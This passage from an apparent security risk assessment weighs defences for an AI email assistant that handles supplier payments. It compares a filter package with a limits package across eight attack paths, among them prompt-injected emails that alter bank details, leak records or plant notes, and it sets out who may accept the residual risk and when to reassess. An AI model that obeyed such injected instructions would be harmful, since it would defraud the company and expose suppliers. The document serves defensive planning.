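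- Each email gets its own session, and the assistant keeps no notes.
- The program stops any task after a fixed number of steps.

| Path | Filter package | Limits package |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (case A): changed bank details | Less likely, and the clerk may catch it | Cut |
| 2 (case B): records sent to a stranger | Less likely | Cut |
| 3 (case C): false summary | Less likely | Cut for the sums, open for the wording around them |
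| 4: planted note | Less likely, and the clerk may catch the change | Cut |
| 5: wording on an invoice | Open if the classifier checks only emails, though the clerk may catch changed bank details | Cut for bank details and other suppliers' records, open for minor fields |
| 6: attacker's text sent to suppliers | Less likely | Reduced to one supplier at a time, if the attacker forges that supplier's address |
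| 7: dishonest clerk | Open | Cut, unless two employees collude |
| 8: endless task | Less likely | Reduced to one short task per email |

The locks on phone numbers and email addresses are easy to forget. Without them, an attacker could use one email to replace a supplier's email address with their own, and a second to request that supplier's invoices.

The filter package doesn't fully cut any path, and its benefit depends on how well the model and the classifier perform against attacks that nobody has written yet. The limits package cuts four paths and shrinks the others. But it requires staff to type in new contact details, unknown senders have to wait for a person to answer, and the assistant doesn't retain information from the previous day. The company could try the limits package for a month and count the emails that end up with the clerk.

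The limits package is the better choice for an assistant that handles payments and reads mail from strangers. The better model and the classifier are also worth adding if they are cheap, since they would make the remaining small errors rarer.

### Who may accept what remains

With the limits package, a hostile email can still make the assistant change something minor, such as a delivery address, so the remaining risk is Medium on the TARA scales. The assessor should rescore the severity from scratch. A fraudster can still try to deceive the employee who enters bank details, but the company faced that risk before it bought the assistant.

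The head of accounts owns this risk and can accept it if the directors have agreed that the owner may accept risks up to Medium. A High or Very High risk should go to the directors, because they answer for the company's money. The clerk can't accept this risk, because path 7 is partly about the clerk. The assistant's maker can't accept it either, because whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome, as OpenAI puts it. The security team should check the evidence and advise, but it shouldn't make the decision, because it doesn't run the accounts department.

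The company also can't simply accept risks to others. Leaked invoices and misleading emails would harm suppliers, who haven't agreed to take those risks. Before accepting them, the owner should check the company's contracts and legal duties.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Limits package; classifier as an extra |
| Residual risk (TARA, study's scales) | Medium: likelihood Very Likely, impact minor |
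| What remains | Wrong entries in minor fields; ordinary fraud against the employee who enters bank details |
| Evidence needed before acceptance | A test that the database refuses the assistant's changes; records of calls to suppliers |
| Accepted by | Head of accounts, within the directors' limit |
| Acceptance expires | After six months, or on any change that requires a new assessment |

### When to assess again

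The acceptance applies only to the assistant that the company assessed. These changes require a new assessment:

| Change | Why it matters | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new or updated tool | A tool that could only read data may gain the ability to change it | The list of tools and the paths through them |
| A new model | It may resist different attacks from the old one | The attack tests, before the switch |
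| A new data source | New people can write what the model reads | The table of who can write what |
| A published attack on the same model or a similar agent | The old tests didn't include it | The attack tests, with the new attack, and the likelihood rating |
| More rights or less supervision | A hijacked assistant could do more | The impact rating and the owner's acceptance |
| Another agent starts to act on the assistant's output | A false summary could cause a payment without anyone reading it | Paths 3 and 6 |

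Some of these changes happen outside the company. The assistant's maker might replace the model overnight, or an outside tool might gain a new function in a routine update. OpenAI recommends keeping new functions switched off until their owner has reviewed them. The company's contract should also require notice of any change of model. Otherwise, the head of accounts could go on accepting the risk based on an assessment of the old model.
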